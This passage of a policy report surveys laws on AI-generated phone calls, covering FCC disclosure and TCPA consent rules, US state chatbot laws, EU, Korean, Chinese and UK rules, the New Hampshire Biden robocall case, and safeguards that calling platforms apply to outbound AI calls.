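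Under the FCC's definition, an "AI-generated call" is an outbound call that uses computational technology or machine learning to produce an artificial or prerecorded voice or a text message. The definition leaves out agents that answer calls, because the TCPA covers only outbound calls. It is otherwise broad, and seems to include a fixed reminder read out by a speech synthesiser that can't hold a conversation. The FCC also asked whether it needed a definition, since the TCPA already covers artificial voices.

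Callers would have to disclose the AI twice. When a business asks for consent to call, it would have to state clearly that the consent may cover AI-generated calls. If the law requires written consent, the agreement would have to authorise AI content specifically. At the start of each call, the caller would have to say that it is using AI-generated technology. The FCC asked whether a special tone or an on-screen icon should accompany the statement, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls from a business but keep receiving its other automated calls.

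The proposal would also exempt people with a speech or hearing disability from the TCPA's consent and identification requirements when they use an artificial voice on a call. The exemption would cover any technology designed to help them communicate by telephone, not just AI, provided the call contains no unsolicited advertisement. It would apply to someone who types sentences for a device to read out, but it is less clear whether it would apply when an agent makes the whole call for someone. The exemption doesn't mention people who avoid the telephone because of some other disability.

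The FCC had not finalized the proposal by May 2026, according to *US Voice AI Regulations 2026* (2026), a guide by the software company Softcery. Until it does, the FCC's rules don't require callers to disclose that they are using an AI. In October the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen its rules by letting political callers use AI voices on calls to mobile phones without prior consent, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

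### Which calls need a disclosure?

Consumer groups supported the FCC's proposal only for some calls. In *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers*, written for the National Consumer Law Center and three other organisations, Saunders and Carter (2024) argued that a simple message giving an appointment time needs no AI disclosure. They reasoned that a person decided the words, and it makes no difference to the patient whether a recorded human or a synthesiser reads them.

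They wanted both disclosures in calls that hold a conversation, and also in calls that clone a particular person's voice or falsely claim to come from a business or government body. A conversational agent can invent false information, and a listener who thinks it is human may not know to doubt it. Their main example is debt collection, where an AI can ask questions to find out how much someone can pay, then press for payment. If its training data are biased, it might make harsher demands of some groups than of others.

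On this view, Elm Street Dental could send a fixed reminder without mentioning AI, but would need the disclosure if the agent could discuss a new time. This distinction is sensible, although many reminder agents will do both, reading a fixed message to most patients and talking only to those who reply.

The groups also disagreed with the FCC about disabled callers. They wanted the definition of "artificial voice" to exclude the voices of assistive devices, rather than include them and then exempt them. People who call using these devices would then not have to meet the conditions of an exemption.

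The FCC raised the case for businesses in its questions. Large companies have collected consent for automated calls over decades and rely on it to place very many calls. If that consent did not cover AI, they would have to contact all of these customers again or risk liability for calls that are now lawful. Customers might also be confused if they refused AI calls and then received one under an earlier, more general consent. The FCC asked whether existing consents should remain valid, either for a limited time or indefinitely.

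These objections are much stronger against requiring new consent than against requiring an opening disclosure. A three-second disclosure on 100,000 calls adds 5,000 minutes, which costs $250 at GPT-Live's rate of $0.05 per minute, before telephone charges. Businesses would lose more from people hanging up when they hear it, but a business has little right to keep people on the line by leaving them misinformed. If the FCC kept old consents valid but required the disclosure, most people who receive these calls would learn what they need to know at little expense to callers.

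### State laws

Several states have acted while the federal proposal waits, but few of their laws were written for telephone calls.

| Law | Who is covered | When the AI must be disclosed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law, 2019 | Anyone using a bot online to deceive people about a sale or a vote | Automatically, to avoid liability | Claims under unfair competition law |
| California AB 2905, 2024 | Callers using automatic equipment to play recorded messages | Automatically, before the message | Breaking an order of the state's utilities commission is a crime |
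| California AB 1609, signed 2026 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | Automatically, if a reasonable person might be misled | Up to $10,000 |
| Maine, September 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | Automatically, if a reasonable consumer might be misled | The state treats it as an unfair trade practice |
| Utah, as amended May 2025 | Suppliers using generative AI in consumer transactions | On a clear request; automatically in some higher-risk conversations | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
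| Pennsylvania, October 2026 | Telemarketers | No duty to disclose, but a ban on deceiving people | Up to $1,000, or $3,000 if the consumer is 60 or older |

California's bot law is the oldest and probably does not cover phone calls. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bans using a bot "online" to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only when the person using the bot also intends to deceive them about the content of the conversation in order to make a sale or influence a vote. A bot called Anna that books appointments accurately would therefore not break this law, even on a website. California AB 410 (2025), a bill to widen the law, stalled in committee and would still have limited "online" to websites and apps. The existing law gives individuals no right to sue, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*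 notes that they may try the state's unfair competition law.

California already required a live person to introduce a recorded telephone message and ask whether the called person agreed to hear it. Under Assembly Bill No. 2905 (2024), the live person must also disclose if the message uses an artificial voice. But the rule concerns equipment that plays prerecorded messages, whereas a voice agent composes its replies during the call. The rule may therefore not cover voice agents, whose artificial voices are the ones people are most likely to mistake for a person. Vermont legislators proposed a nearly identical rule in *H.829* (2026), which went to a committee in January and was still there at its last recorded action.

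California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 in September 2026. The law applies to large businesses, with a revenue threshold of $500 million. It requires them to disclose customer service chatbots and to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a human within 15 minutes of a request, or to book an appointment within one business day. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) adds that they may not present a chatbot as human. When the bill passed the Assembly in May, it also covered customer service by telephone, according to its sponsor (Office of Assemblymember Zbur, 2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), which summarizes the signed law, describes the right to reach a human only on a company's website, so the law's effect on voice agents is uncertain.

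Maine's law fits the Elm Street call best. According to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a business must disclose that it is using AI whenever a reasonable consumer could believe they are talking to a person. Nobody has to prove that the business meant to deceive. The law doesn't specify when in the conversation the disclosure must come, so a telemarketer could try to delay it. But a court would be unlikely to accept a disclosure made after the purchase, because the customer would have been misled while deciding whether to buy.

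In Utah, a business usually has to disclose that a caller is an AI only if the patient makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether the caller is human. "Are you a real person?" should qualify, but "You sound funny, is this a recording?" might not. In higher-risk conversations connected with licensed occupations, such as those involving health or financial services, the business must disclose the AI prominently without being asked. An agent that only moves an appointment may fall outside this rule, while one that asks about a patient's symptoms is much more likely to be covered. Utah also protects businesses from penalties for answering a disclosure request badly if the AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction, which gives cautious companies a reason to do more than the law requires.

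Pennsylvania's amended telemarketing law bans using synthetic messages to defraud, deceive or mislead a telephone subscriber, and bans attempts to disguise a telemarketer's name or number, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Pennsylvania Strengthens Telemarketing Protections* (2026). An agent that says it is human when asked could break this law, but one that never raises the subject might not. Consumers can sue for actual damages or $100, whichever is greater.

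These laws are only a small part of recent chatbot legislation. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states that had passed laws on consumer-facing AI systems by June 2026. Many of the laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance. Washington, Connecticut and New York require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours during a long one. Many companion laws exempt customer service, so they would not apply to the dental practice's agent.

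California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that offer generative AI to embed a disclosure in the content it produces, with a $5,000 fine for violations, according to Z107.7 FM's *New AI Transparency and Companion Chatbot Laws going into effect statewide*. The original act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment that Newsom signed in 2026 removed that threshold and shifted the emphasis from visible or audible notices to embedded ones meant for software. People on a phone call can't hear an embedded disclosure, so the change does little to tell them they are talking to an AI.

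### The federal attempt to override state rules

A national telemarketer has to follow all of these rules. The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a lighter federal standard. In September 2025, the FCC asked whether state and local AI laws were obstructing telecommunications. PYMNTS reported that industry commenters urged the agency to override such laws under Section 253 of the Communications Act. That section lets the FCC set aside state rules that prevent companies from providing telecommunications services.

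More than 20 attorneys general objected that the state AI laws in question were not "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks" (quoted in Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other groups argued that Congress had never given the FCC power over state AI rules (EPIC, 2026). The attorneys general's objection is persuasive for disclosure laws, because a duty to say "I'm an AI assistant" falls on the dental practice and does not stop any telephone company from carrying its calls.

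On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), these include laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, so a business could argue that a disclosure law forces it to speak. The order also told the FCC to open a proceeding on a possible national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the next day that it would do so (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). He later told Congress that the commission was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

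A standard for AI models doesn't have to affect what callers say. If it required developers to report on their models' training and risks, a business could comply with both the standard and Maine's law. The two would conflict only if the FCC claimed that the standard also determines what businesses must tell the public during a conversation.

No federal measure has yet removed a state's disclosure duty. The main ones of the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Pressure can still lead states to weaken their laws without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The leading bill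 in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would limit some state rules for AI developers but preserve those for businesses that deploy AI, so Maine's and Utah's laws, which regulate the business using the agent, would probably survive.

### The European Union's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies in all member states, requires providers to design AI systems so that people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name. The provider can leave out this notice if, given the circumstances, the AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". According to the act's preamble, providers of systems also meant for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability should take those people's characteristics into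 account.

That exception resembles the one in OpenAI's usage policies. It should rarely apply to outbound AI callers with natural voices, since people often can't tell those voices from human ones.

The dental practice is the deployer because it is the business that uses the system. Article 50 doesn't generally require deployers to announce that an ordinary conversation is with an AI, but they must disclose deepfakes, including audio that imitates a real person and would falsely seem authentic. If the practice cloned its dentist's voice for reminder calls, it would have to disclose that the voice was artificial, even if the dentist had agreed to the cloning.

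This division makes it harder for a dishonest customer to hide the AI, because the provider must build the disclosure into the product. A provider that only tells customers to disclose the AI, as OpenAI's policies do, may not have done enough if customers can still switch the disclosure off. When one company develops the model and a calling platform sells the finished agent, it may be unclear which one is the provider. The platform is the more natural choice if it sells the agent under its own name, and it also controls how the call opens.

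Providers of systems that generate audio must also mark their output in a form that software can detect. Violations of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that most of the act was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and that EU negotiators agreed on amendments that spring. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the software marks. For people who receive calls, the duty that matters is the duty to inform them, and the Commission did not propose delaying it.

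### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer products or services based on generative AI must tell users in advance that AI is involved and label what the AI produces. Companies that fail to notify users can be fined up to 30 million won, although the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The act distinguishes users from people affected by an AI system. If a clinic rents a voice agent, the clinic may count as the user and its patients only as affected people, so the notice could go to the clinic instead of the patients.

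China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Online services must add a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm to synthetic audio, at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". None of the other countries has come as close to a common sound for artificial voices. The rules suit audio files better than phone calls, because a live call has no file to carry metadata and someone who doesn't know the signal could mistake it for a fault on the line.

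The United Kingdom's 2003 rules on electronic marketing require automated marketing calls to give the caller's name and an address or freephone number. The rules do not mention AI, so a call could comply without disclosing that the speaker is an AI.

### Enforcement

Wiley Connect's survey of state chatbot laws explains who can enforce them but reports no case of anyone being penalized for failing to disclose an AI. The best-known American case about an AI voice on the telephone, the imitation of President Biden in New Hampshire, involved other laws. A jury acquitted the political consultant behind it of voter suppression, but he faced fines and civil damages under federal law, according to Swenson.

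Most disclosure laws are new, and violations are hard to notice because a person who believes an AI caller is human has no reason to complain. Regulators could look for violations themselves by signing up for calls and recording what the agents say. Utah's rule is easy to test this way, since an investigator only has to ask whether the caller is human. In Maine, the investigator would need to show that a reasonable consumer could have been misled, and a recording might be enough to prove that. California's bot law would be the hardest to enforce, even if it covered telephone calls, because the state would have to prove what the business intended.

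## Consent rules for calls with artificial voices

In the United States, the TCPA requires prior consent for most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. If a patient never agreed to receive such a call from Elm Street Dental, the call can still be illegal even when the agent says that it is an AI and names the practice. Unlike the disclosure laws, the TCPA applies before the call is placed, and it lets the person called sue for a fixed sum per call.

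### Which calls need consent

Congress passed the act in 1991, when the typical automated call was a recording. The act did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded", so a company could later argue that the voice of a machine able to hold a conversation was neither. The FCC rejected that argument in February 2024, when its commissioners ruled unanimously in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that AI-generated voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". The ruling covers invented voices as well as clones of real people.

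The consent a caller needs depends on the phone and the purpose of the call.

| Phone | Purpose | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Emergency affecting health or safety | None |
| Mobile | Information, such as a change of appointment | Prior express consent, spoken or written |
| Mobile | Certain delivery notices, bank fraud alerts and healthcare messages | None, if the call is free to the called person and within set limits |
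| Mobile | Political message | Prior express consent, spoken or written |
| Mobile | Advertising | Prior express written consent |
| Home landline | Information or political message | None for up to three calls in 30 days, or three a week from a healthcare provider |
| Home landline | Advertising | Prior express written consent |
| Business landline | Any | Usually none under this rule |

A patient who gives the practice a mobile number when registering has generally consented to calls about their care. Written consent requires a signed agreement, on paper or electronic, that authorises advertising calls with an artificial voice to that number. The practice can't make signing a condition of treatment.

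A call counts as advertising if any part of it includes or introduces an advertisement, so a dental practice's reminder that ends with an offer of tooth whitening needs written consent. With a recording, the practice knows in advance whether the message contains an offer, but a conversational agent might mention a discount in answer to a question about prices or as an unprompted helpful suggestion. A practice that has only ordinary consent should instruct its agent not to sell anything and check transcripts to make sure it doesn't.

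Relying on consent is safer than relying on the healthcare exemption for calls to mobiles, which suits a fixed reminder better than a conversation. The exemption allows at most one message a day and three a week, and a voice message should generally last no more than a minute. Finding a new appointment can easily take longer. The call also must not use up the patient's allowance of minutes, and the practice may have no way to ensure this.

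Under the exemption for bank fraud alerts, people receive unrequested automated calls from their banks about suspicious payments, so a similar call from a fraudster doesn't look unusual. The FCC amended the exemption in October 2026 to make fraud alerts easier to send.

### Why the ruling is not a ban

Under the FCC's 2024 ruling, calls with AI voices are legal but subject to the same restrictions as other calls with artificial or prerecorded voices, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The headline of the news release announcing the ruling, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", is therefore misleading. The FCC acknowledged in the ruling that not all AI calls are deceptive or annoying, and left people to choose whether to receive them.

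The ruling also applies only to outbound calls. When a patient phones the practice and an AI agent answers, the practice doesn't need consent under the TCPA. If the line drops and the agent calls back, that second call is outbound. The patient's number and the reason for the original call will usually be enough to show consent to the callback, but not to a sales call a week later.

Most business landlines fall outside the rule too, because the act restricts artificial voices only on calls to homes, mobiles and a few protected lines, such as emergency numbers. When Gemini phones a restaurant's landline to book a table, this part of the act doesn't require the restaurant's prior consent. The rule does cover calls to a tradesman's mobile, even if he uses the phone only for work.

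### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known AI robocalls went out on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters heard an imitation of President Biden's voice urging them to skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. The calls displayed the number of a prominent local Democrat. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged the calls, later said he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI, according to Swenson.

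The FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put the calls onto the network (Cooley, *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA*, 2024), and released its ruling on AI voices on 8 February. In May it proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo. Lingo settled for $1 million in August, and the FCC imposed the full $6 million on Kramer in September.

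The FCC fined Kramer and Lingo over the caller's number, not the use of an AI voice. It accused Kramer of faking the number with intent to defraud. It accused Lingo of wrongly vouching for that number under the caller authentication system (Gomez, 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). Kramer would have faced the same charge if he had faked the number but hired a human impressionist.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary had no official standing, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

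An older case is better evidence of what the consent rule can do. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent recorded calls to tens of thousands of people in largely Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA. It had to prove only that the two men had used a recorded voice without consent, not that anyone had believed the message.

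### A recording or a live agent?

Kramer's calls played a fixed message. A voice agent that listens and replies is harder to classify because, like a human caller, it can answer questions, notice that it has reached the wrong person, and hang up when asked. A company could argue that the act was meant for machines that can't respond to the person they call.

The act's wording gives this argument a little support, but only for calls to homes. For those calls, the act restricts using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", and a company could claim that a conversation isn't a message. The part on mobiles doesn't include that phrase and restricts any non-emergency call that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice.

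The FCC's ruling makes no exception for technologies that "purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent". It relies partly on a 2020 decision that soundboard calls need consent. In these calls, a human worker listens to the called person and answers by choosing recorded clips to play. The case for exempting an AI call with no human on the line is even weaker. But soundboard clips are recordings and most of an AI's sentences are new, so the FCC's case for AI depends on the word "artificial".

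The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in 2023 that an artificial voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act includes "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". But the case concerned text messages, so the court did not have to decide how the act applies to an AI caller. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a district court had likewise ruled in 2022 that texts from a chatbot didn't use a "voice", rejecting the plaintiff's argument that they had one in a metaphorical sense. No court appears to have ruled yet on a conversational AI that speaks.

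In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over faxed advertisements, that district courts must interpret the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) themselves in lawsuits brought under it. They must give the FCC's interpretation respect but don't have to follow it. Many district courts had treated the FCC's interpretations as binding because a separate law sends direct challenges to the commission's orders to the appeals courts.

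A defendant can now argue in any district court that the FCC misread "artificial". That argument will probably fail for an ordinary AI caller, since the word usually covers a machine-made voice. The soundboard ruling is less secure, because a human takes part throughout the call. The written consent requirement may also be vulnerable, because the act requires only "prior express consent" and the FCC added "written" for advertising in its own rules. A court might decide that a patient's spoken agreement is enough.

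Recent decisions also suggest that callers may avoid the consent rule if a recorded or artificial voice plays only after the call has begun. In *Moore v. Farmers Group*, decided in October 2025, a live operator spoke to the plaintiff and then tried to transfer the call, which triggered a recording that the number was on a do-not-call list, according to Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call Does Not*. The court reasoned that to "make" a call means to place or start it, so the rule doesn't cover a recording that plays later. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, which concerned a text message with a video attached. It held that the act regulates how a call begins, not every artificial voice that accompanies it, Mondaq reports.

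| Who speaks on the call | Is consent likely to be necessary? |
|---|---|
| AI from the first word | Yes, under the 2024 ruling |
| AI first, then a human | Yes, because an artificial voice began the call |
| A human playing recorded clips | Yes, under the soundboard ruling, though a court could disagree |
| A human first, then AI | Perhaps not, on the reasoning in *Moore* and *Howard* |

A telemarketer could therefore pay someone to say hello on thousands of calls and pass each one to an AI a few seconds later. Neither case involved such a deliberate handover, and a judge might well treat the greeting as a sham. Bulk texting already raises the same problem. Joe Shields has petitioned the FCC to treat a texting system as an autodialer if its only human worker is there to click "send", and the commission sought comment on the petition in September 2026.

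### What unlawful calls can cost

Someone who receives an unlawful call can claim their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. A court can raise the sum to as much as $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly.

If Elm Street Dental's agent called 1,000 patients on their mobiles to offer whitening without their written consent, the practice could owe $500,000, or up to $1.5 million if it knew about the rule. By comparison, it would pay $150 for GPT-Live's voice if each call lasted three minutes.

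Honest mistakes can also be expensive. If the practice makes 1,000 permitted reminder calls but 30 of the patients have given up their numbers, the agent will reach 30 strangers who never consented. At $500 per call, that is $15,000. An automatic retry that calls each stranger a second time would double the bill. Callers can check the FCC's database of reassigned numbers before dialing.

These sums deter a business only if people sue. If each whitening call earns the practice an average of $2, it loses money only if more than one call in 250 leads to a $500 payment. Few people would go to court alone over one call. A class action raises the practice's risk because one patient can sue for everyone on the list. A fraudster who hides abroad under a false name has little to fear from either kind of lawsuit.

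The called person also has to show that the voice was artificial. In *Blair v. Assurance IQ*, the court let a claim go ahead partly because the plaintiff described the speaker's tone, cadence and timing as unnatural, according to Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*. The court dismissed his claim for triple damages because he had not alleged a wilful or knowing breach. Listeners did so badly in the experiments on synthetic voices that few people will be able to describe a good full-duplex voice as unnatural. An agent that says it is an AI provides the evidence they need, so a business without consent has one more reason to hide that the caller is an AI.

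### Withdrawing consent

People who have agreed to automated calls can withdraw their consent. Rules that the FCC adopted in 2024 let them do so by any reasonable method and required callers to comply within ten business days. One part of those rules, known as "revoke all", would have applied a request to stop one kind of informational call to every later robocall from the same company. A patient who opted out of appointment reminders would also have stopped automated calls about test results.

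Businesses objected, and the FCC delayed the "revoke all" rule twice, the second time until January 2027, as Kelley Drye's *Important “Robocall” Regulatory Updates* (2026) reported. In October 2026, before the rule took effect, the FCC replaced it with new rules, effective from 25 November, which *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* summarises. A company may now treat a request to stop one category of informational call as covering only that category. But if the person objects to a marketing call, the company has to stop all its marketing calls.

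The new rules also let a company choose a single way for people to withdraw consent, as long as it clearly discloses the method during the call. The method can be a voice or keypad option on the call, standard words such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number. If the company doesn't choose one, it must still accept any reasonable request.

This produces an odd result for conversational AI. Suppose the practice's agent says that patients can stop reminders on its website, and a patient replies, "Just take me off your list." The agent can recognize the request, but the practice may be free to ignore it because the patient used the wrong method. Such a restriction makes some sense for a recording, since nobody is listening. But a voice agent with access to the calling list could remove the number during the call, so a well-run practice has little reason to ask for anything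 more.

The FCC is considering further changes, including to how quickly callers must act on a request and whether people should be able to stop all informational calls at once. It will accept replies to comments until 28 December.

### The request to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026, nine weeks before the midterm elections, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices on calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) confirms that the waiver would cover AI-generated voices and apply to anyone making noncommercial political calls.

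According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the petition accepts the conditions that already apply to such calls on home landlines. A caller could ring each number no more than three times in 30 days. It would have to provide an automated way to opt out and keep its own do-not-call list, and the recipient couldn't be charged for the call.

Club for Growth argues that the current rules discourage political speech, and that AI would help campaigns and pollsters reach more voters, including in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, told Swenson that political speech deserves at least the treatment the FCC gives calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments. The group also wants the same rule to apply to mobiles and landlines.

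The comparison between campaign calls and delivery calls is weak, because someone who gets a delivery call has ordered a parcel, and the number of parcels limits the number of calls. A voter has done nothing to invite a campaign's call. The comparison with landlines is better, because the same message interrupts the same person whichever phone rings. But it could equally justify requiring consent for calls to landlines.

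Political callers have already made the free-speech argument to the Supreme Court. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), they asked it to strike down the restriction on automated calls to mobiles. The Court kept the restriction and removed only an exception for collecting government debts, because that exception favoured some speech over other speech based on its content. An exemption for political calls alone could face the same objection. Campaigns can already have volunteers phone voters by hand without prior consent, so the rule limits their use of machines more than what they may say.

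Opponents doubt that the proposed conditions would protect anyone. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) points out that a limit of three calls per caller in 30 days would do little, because many campaigns, committees and non-profits could each make three. Twenty groups could call a voter 60 times in that period, or twice a day. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, so a voter who objected in the last ten days before an election might keep getting calls until it was over.

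Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the change could weaken a major deterrent. The fine for Wohl and Burkman supports his point, since it depended on the lack of consent. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that a conversational AI could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate voters with incomplete information. EPIC argued that there is no workable definition of a political call. A poll that mostly criticises one candidate, or a call that asks for a donation, would be hard to classify under any definition.

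The request was still pending at the end of October, and the FCC appears not to have ruled on it since. The midterms have passed, but the requested exemption is general, so the FCC could still grant it in time for later elections.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

European consent rules focus on marketing. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing calls by automated systems "without human intervention", and lets each member state decide whether marketing calls by humans need consent or only a chance to object. A conversational AI that works alone fits this wording more easily than the TCPA's, because the directive's wording depends on whether a human takes part rather than on what the voice is like. A dental practice in France or Spain wouldn't need marketing consent for a simple reminder, though it would need a lawful basis to use the patient's data.

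The United Kingdom also requires prior consent for automated marketing calls, but its 2003 rules refer to calls "comprising recorded matter". A company could argue that an AI that composes its replies isn't playing a recording, and so should follow the looser rules for live calls, which let businesses phone people who have neither objected nor joined the national opt-out register. This argument may fail because the same rules define an automated system as one that transmits sounds "which are not live speech", but it is more plausible under the British wording than under the EU's. British and European regulators can fine companies for unlawful calls, but people who receive them can't claim a fixed sum per call, as Americans can.

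## Limits that calling platforms place on outbound calls

Consent laws are mostly enforced after an unlawful call, through lawsuits and fines. A calling platform can stop the call beforehand by refusing to dial. How much harm this prevents depends on which rules its software enforces and which ones the customer only promises to follow.

### From a request to a ringing phone

The checks belong in a separate program between the agent and the telephone line. The agent requests a call, and the program dials only if every check passes. This is safer than putting the rules in the agent's instructions, because models sometimes ignore instructions and a fraudster who writes the instructions could leave the rules out.

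A thorough platform could check a call in eight steps.

| Step | What software can enforce | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verified customer | No calls until the identity check is complete | Whether someone else is behind the account |
| 2. Approved purpose | No calls with a script that has changed since approval | Whether the stated purpose is the real one |
| 3. Consent record | No call to a number without a record | Whether the person really agreed |
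| 4. Do-not-call lists | No calls to listed numbers | Whether a claimed exception applies |
| 5. Local time | No calls outside permitted hours | Where a mobile phone's owner is |
| 6. Excluded numbers | No calls to emergency services or premium-rate lines | Whether the list of such numbers is complete |
| 7. Caps | Maximum attempts per number, calls per day and simultaneous calls | Whether several accounts belong to one customer |
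| 8. Human approval | Unusual calls wait for a reviewer | Whether the customer's explanation is true |

The platform can verify the customer and approve the purpose when a campaign begins. It should check the do-not-call lists again just before each call, since someone may have opted out in the meantime. If a check can't run, the program should hold the call.

Consent records are a weak point because a customer can invent one for every number on a bought list. Platform staff could contact a random sample of the people listed and ask whether they had agreed to be called. If a tenth of the records were false, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). Sampling would rarely catch a fraudster who hides one false record among thousands of real ones.

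US rules have long restricted telemarketing calls to homes to between 8 am and 9 pm in the called person's local time. That time is hard to check because people keep their mobile numbers when they move. A call to a New York number at 8 am may reach someone in California, where it is 5 am. A platform that calls only between 11 am and 9 pm New York time stays within the permitted hours across the 48 contiguous states, but loses three hours of calling a day.

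OpenAI's direct calls accept only numbers in full international format, which should rule out short emergency numbers such as 911. However, emergency centres and hospital wards also have ordinary phone numbers, so a platform still needs a list of those to block.

A human reviewer is most useful when a rule would be too crude. If a customer's script mentions a bank's fraud team, for example, the reviewer can call the bank on a published number and ask whether it hired the customer, instead of taking the customer's word for it.

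### Duties during the call

When someone says "stop calling me", the agent should confirm the request, and the platform should block the number for all campaigns run by the customer that placed the call. Letting people also opt out by pressing a key makes this more reliable. OpenAI notifies the platform's server of key presses during a GPT-Live call, so the server can block the number even if the model misunderstands what the person said.

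A transfer to a person works only if somebody is there to answer. If the practice is closed, the agent should offer a time when staff will call back. OpenAI's AI phone support can't connect callers to a person, submit a report or start an account review. That is tolerable on a line that people choose to call with general questions, but it would be much worse on an outbound call, where the other person may have an urgent reason to object.

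### What companies require

OpenAI uses a technical block to stop unapproved organisations from making direct outbound calls, but its telephone guide doesn't state what an organisation must do to qualify for approval.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain no clause specifically on outbound calls, but they require customers to follow the documentation. Customers who create a voice from a written description must clearly disclose that its speech is AI-generated, with no exception for cases where this is obvious.

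A customer can also put GPT-Live on a call without asking OpenAI to dial. Telnyx's *Build outbound AI calls with Python and OpenAI GPT-Live* describes how a customer's application can place the call through Telnyx, a telephone provider, and connect the audio to the model once the call is answered. OpenAI lists Telnyx and Twilio as partners for outbound calls. Its guide mentions the approval requirement only for calls that OpenAI dials. If other calls don't need approval, the telephone provider's rules are the main limit on them, and OpenAI may not learn which number the customer dialled.

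Twilio's Voice Services Policy (2024) makes telemarketers responsible for obtaining consent, checking do-not-call lists, identifying themselves and honouring opt-outs. It also bans misleading caller numbers, "an unacceptable number of complaints", many unanswered calls from one number in a month, and a low average call length. The policy gives no figures for any of these limits.

Twilio can measure unanswered calls and call length without relying on what the customer reports, but both measures are better at detecting crude robocalls than conversational fraud. ViKing's scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average, while a legitimate appointment reminder may take 20 seconds.

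The table below adds rules from four other companies. Retell's rule comes from *Outbound calls disconnect immediately*, an answer on its community forum. The others come from Voximplant's *AI Tools Policy*, the terms of a small vendor called ViciAgent, and Bland's guide to a phone plan for personal AI agents.

| Rule | Company | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No direct outbound calls until the company enables them | OpenAI | Technical block |
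| US destinations only, on the company's own phone service | Retell | Technical block |
| US and Canadian numbers, one call at a time, 60 minutes per call | Bland | Plan limits that software can enforce |
| Permitted hours and do-not-call filtering | ViciAgent | Software tools |
| Consent for each call and accurate identity records | ViciAgent | Contract |
| Consent and do-not-call checks for telemarketing | Twilio | Contract |
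| No undisclosed impersonation, no voice cloning without consent | Voximplant | Contract |

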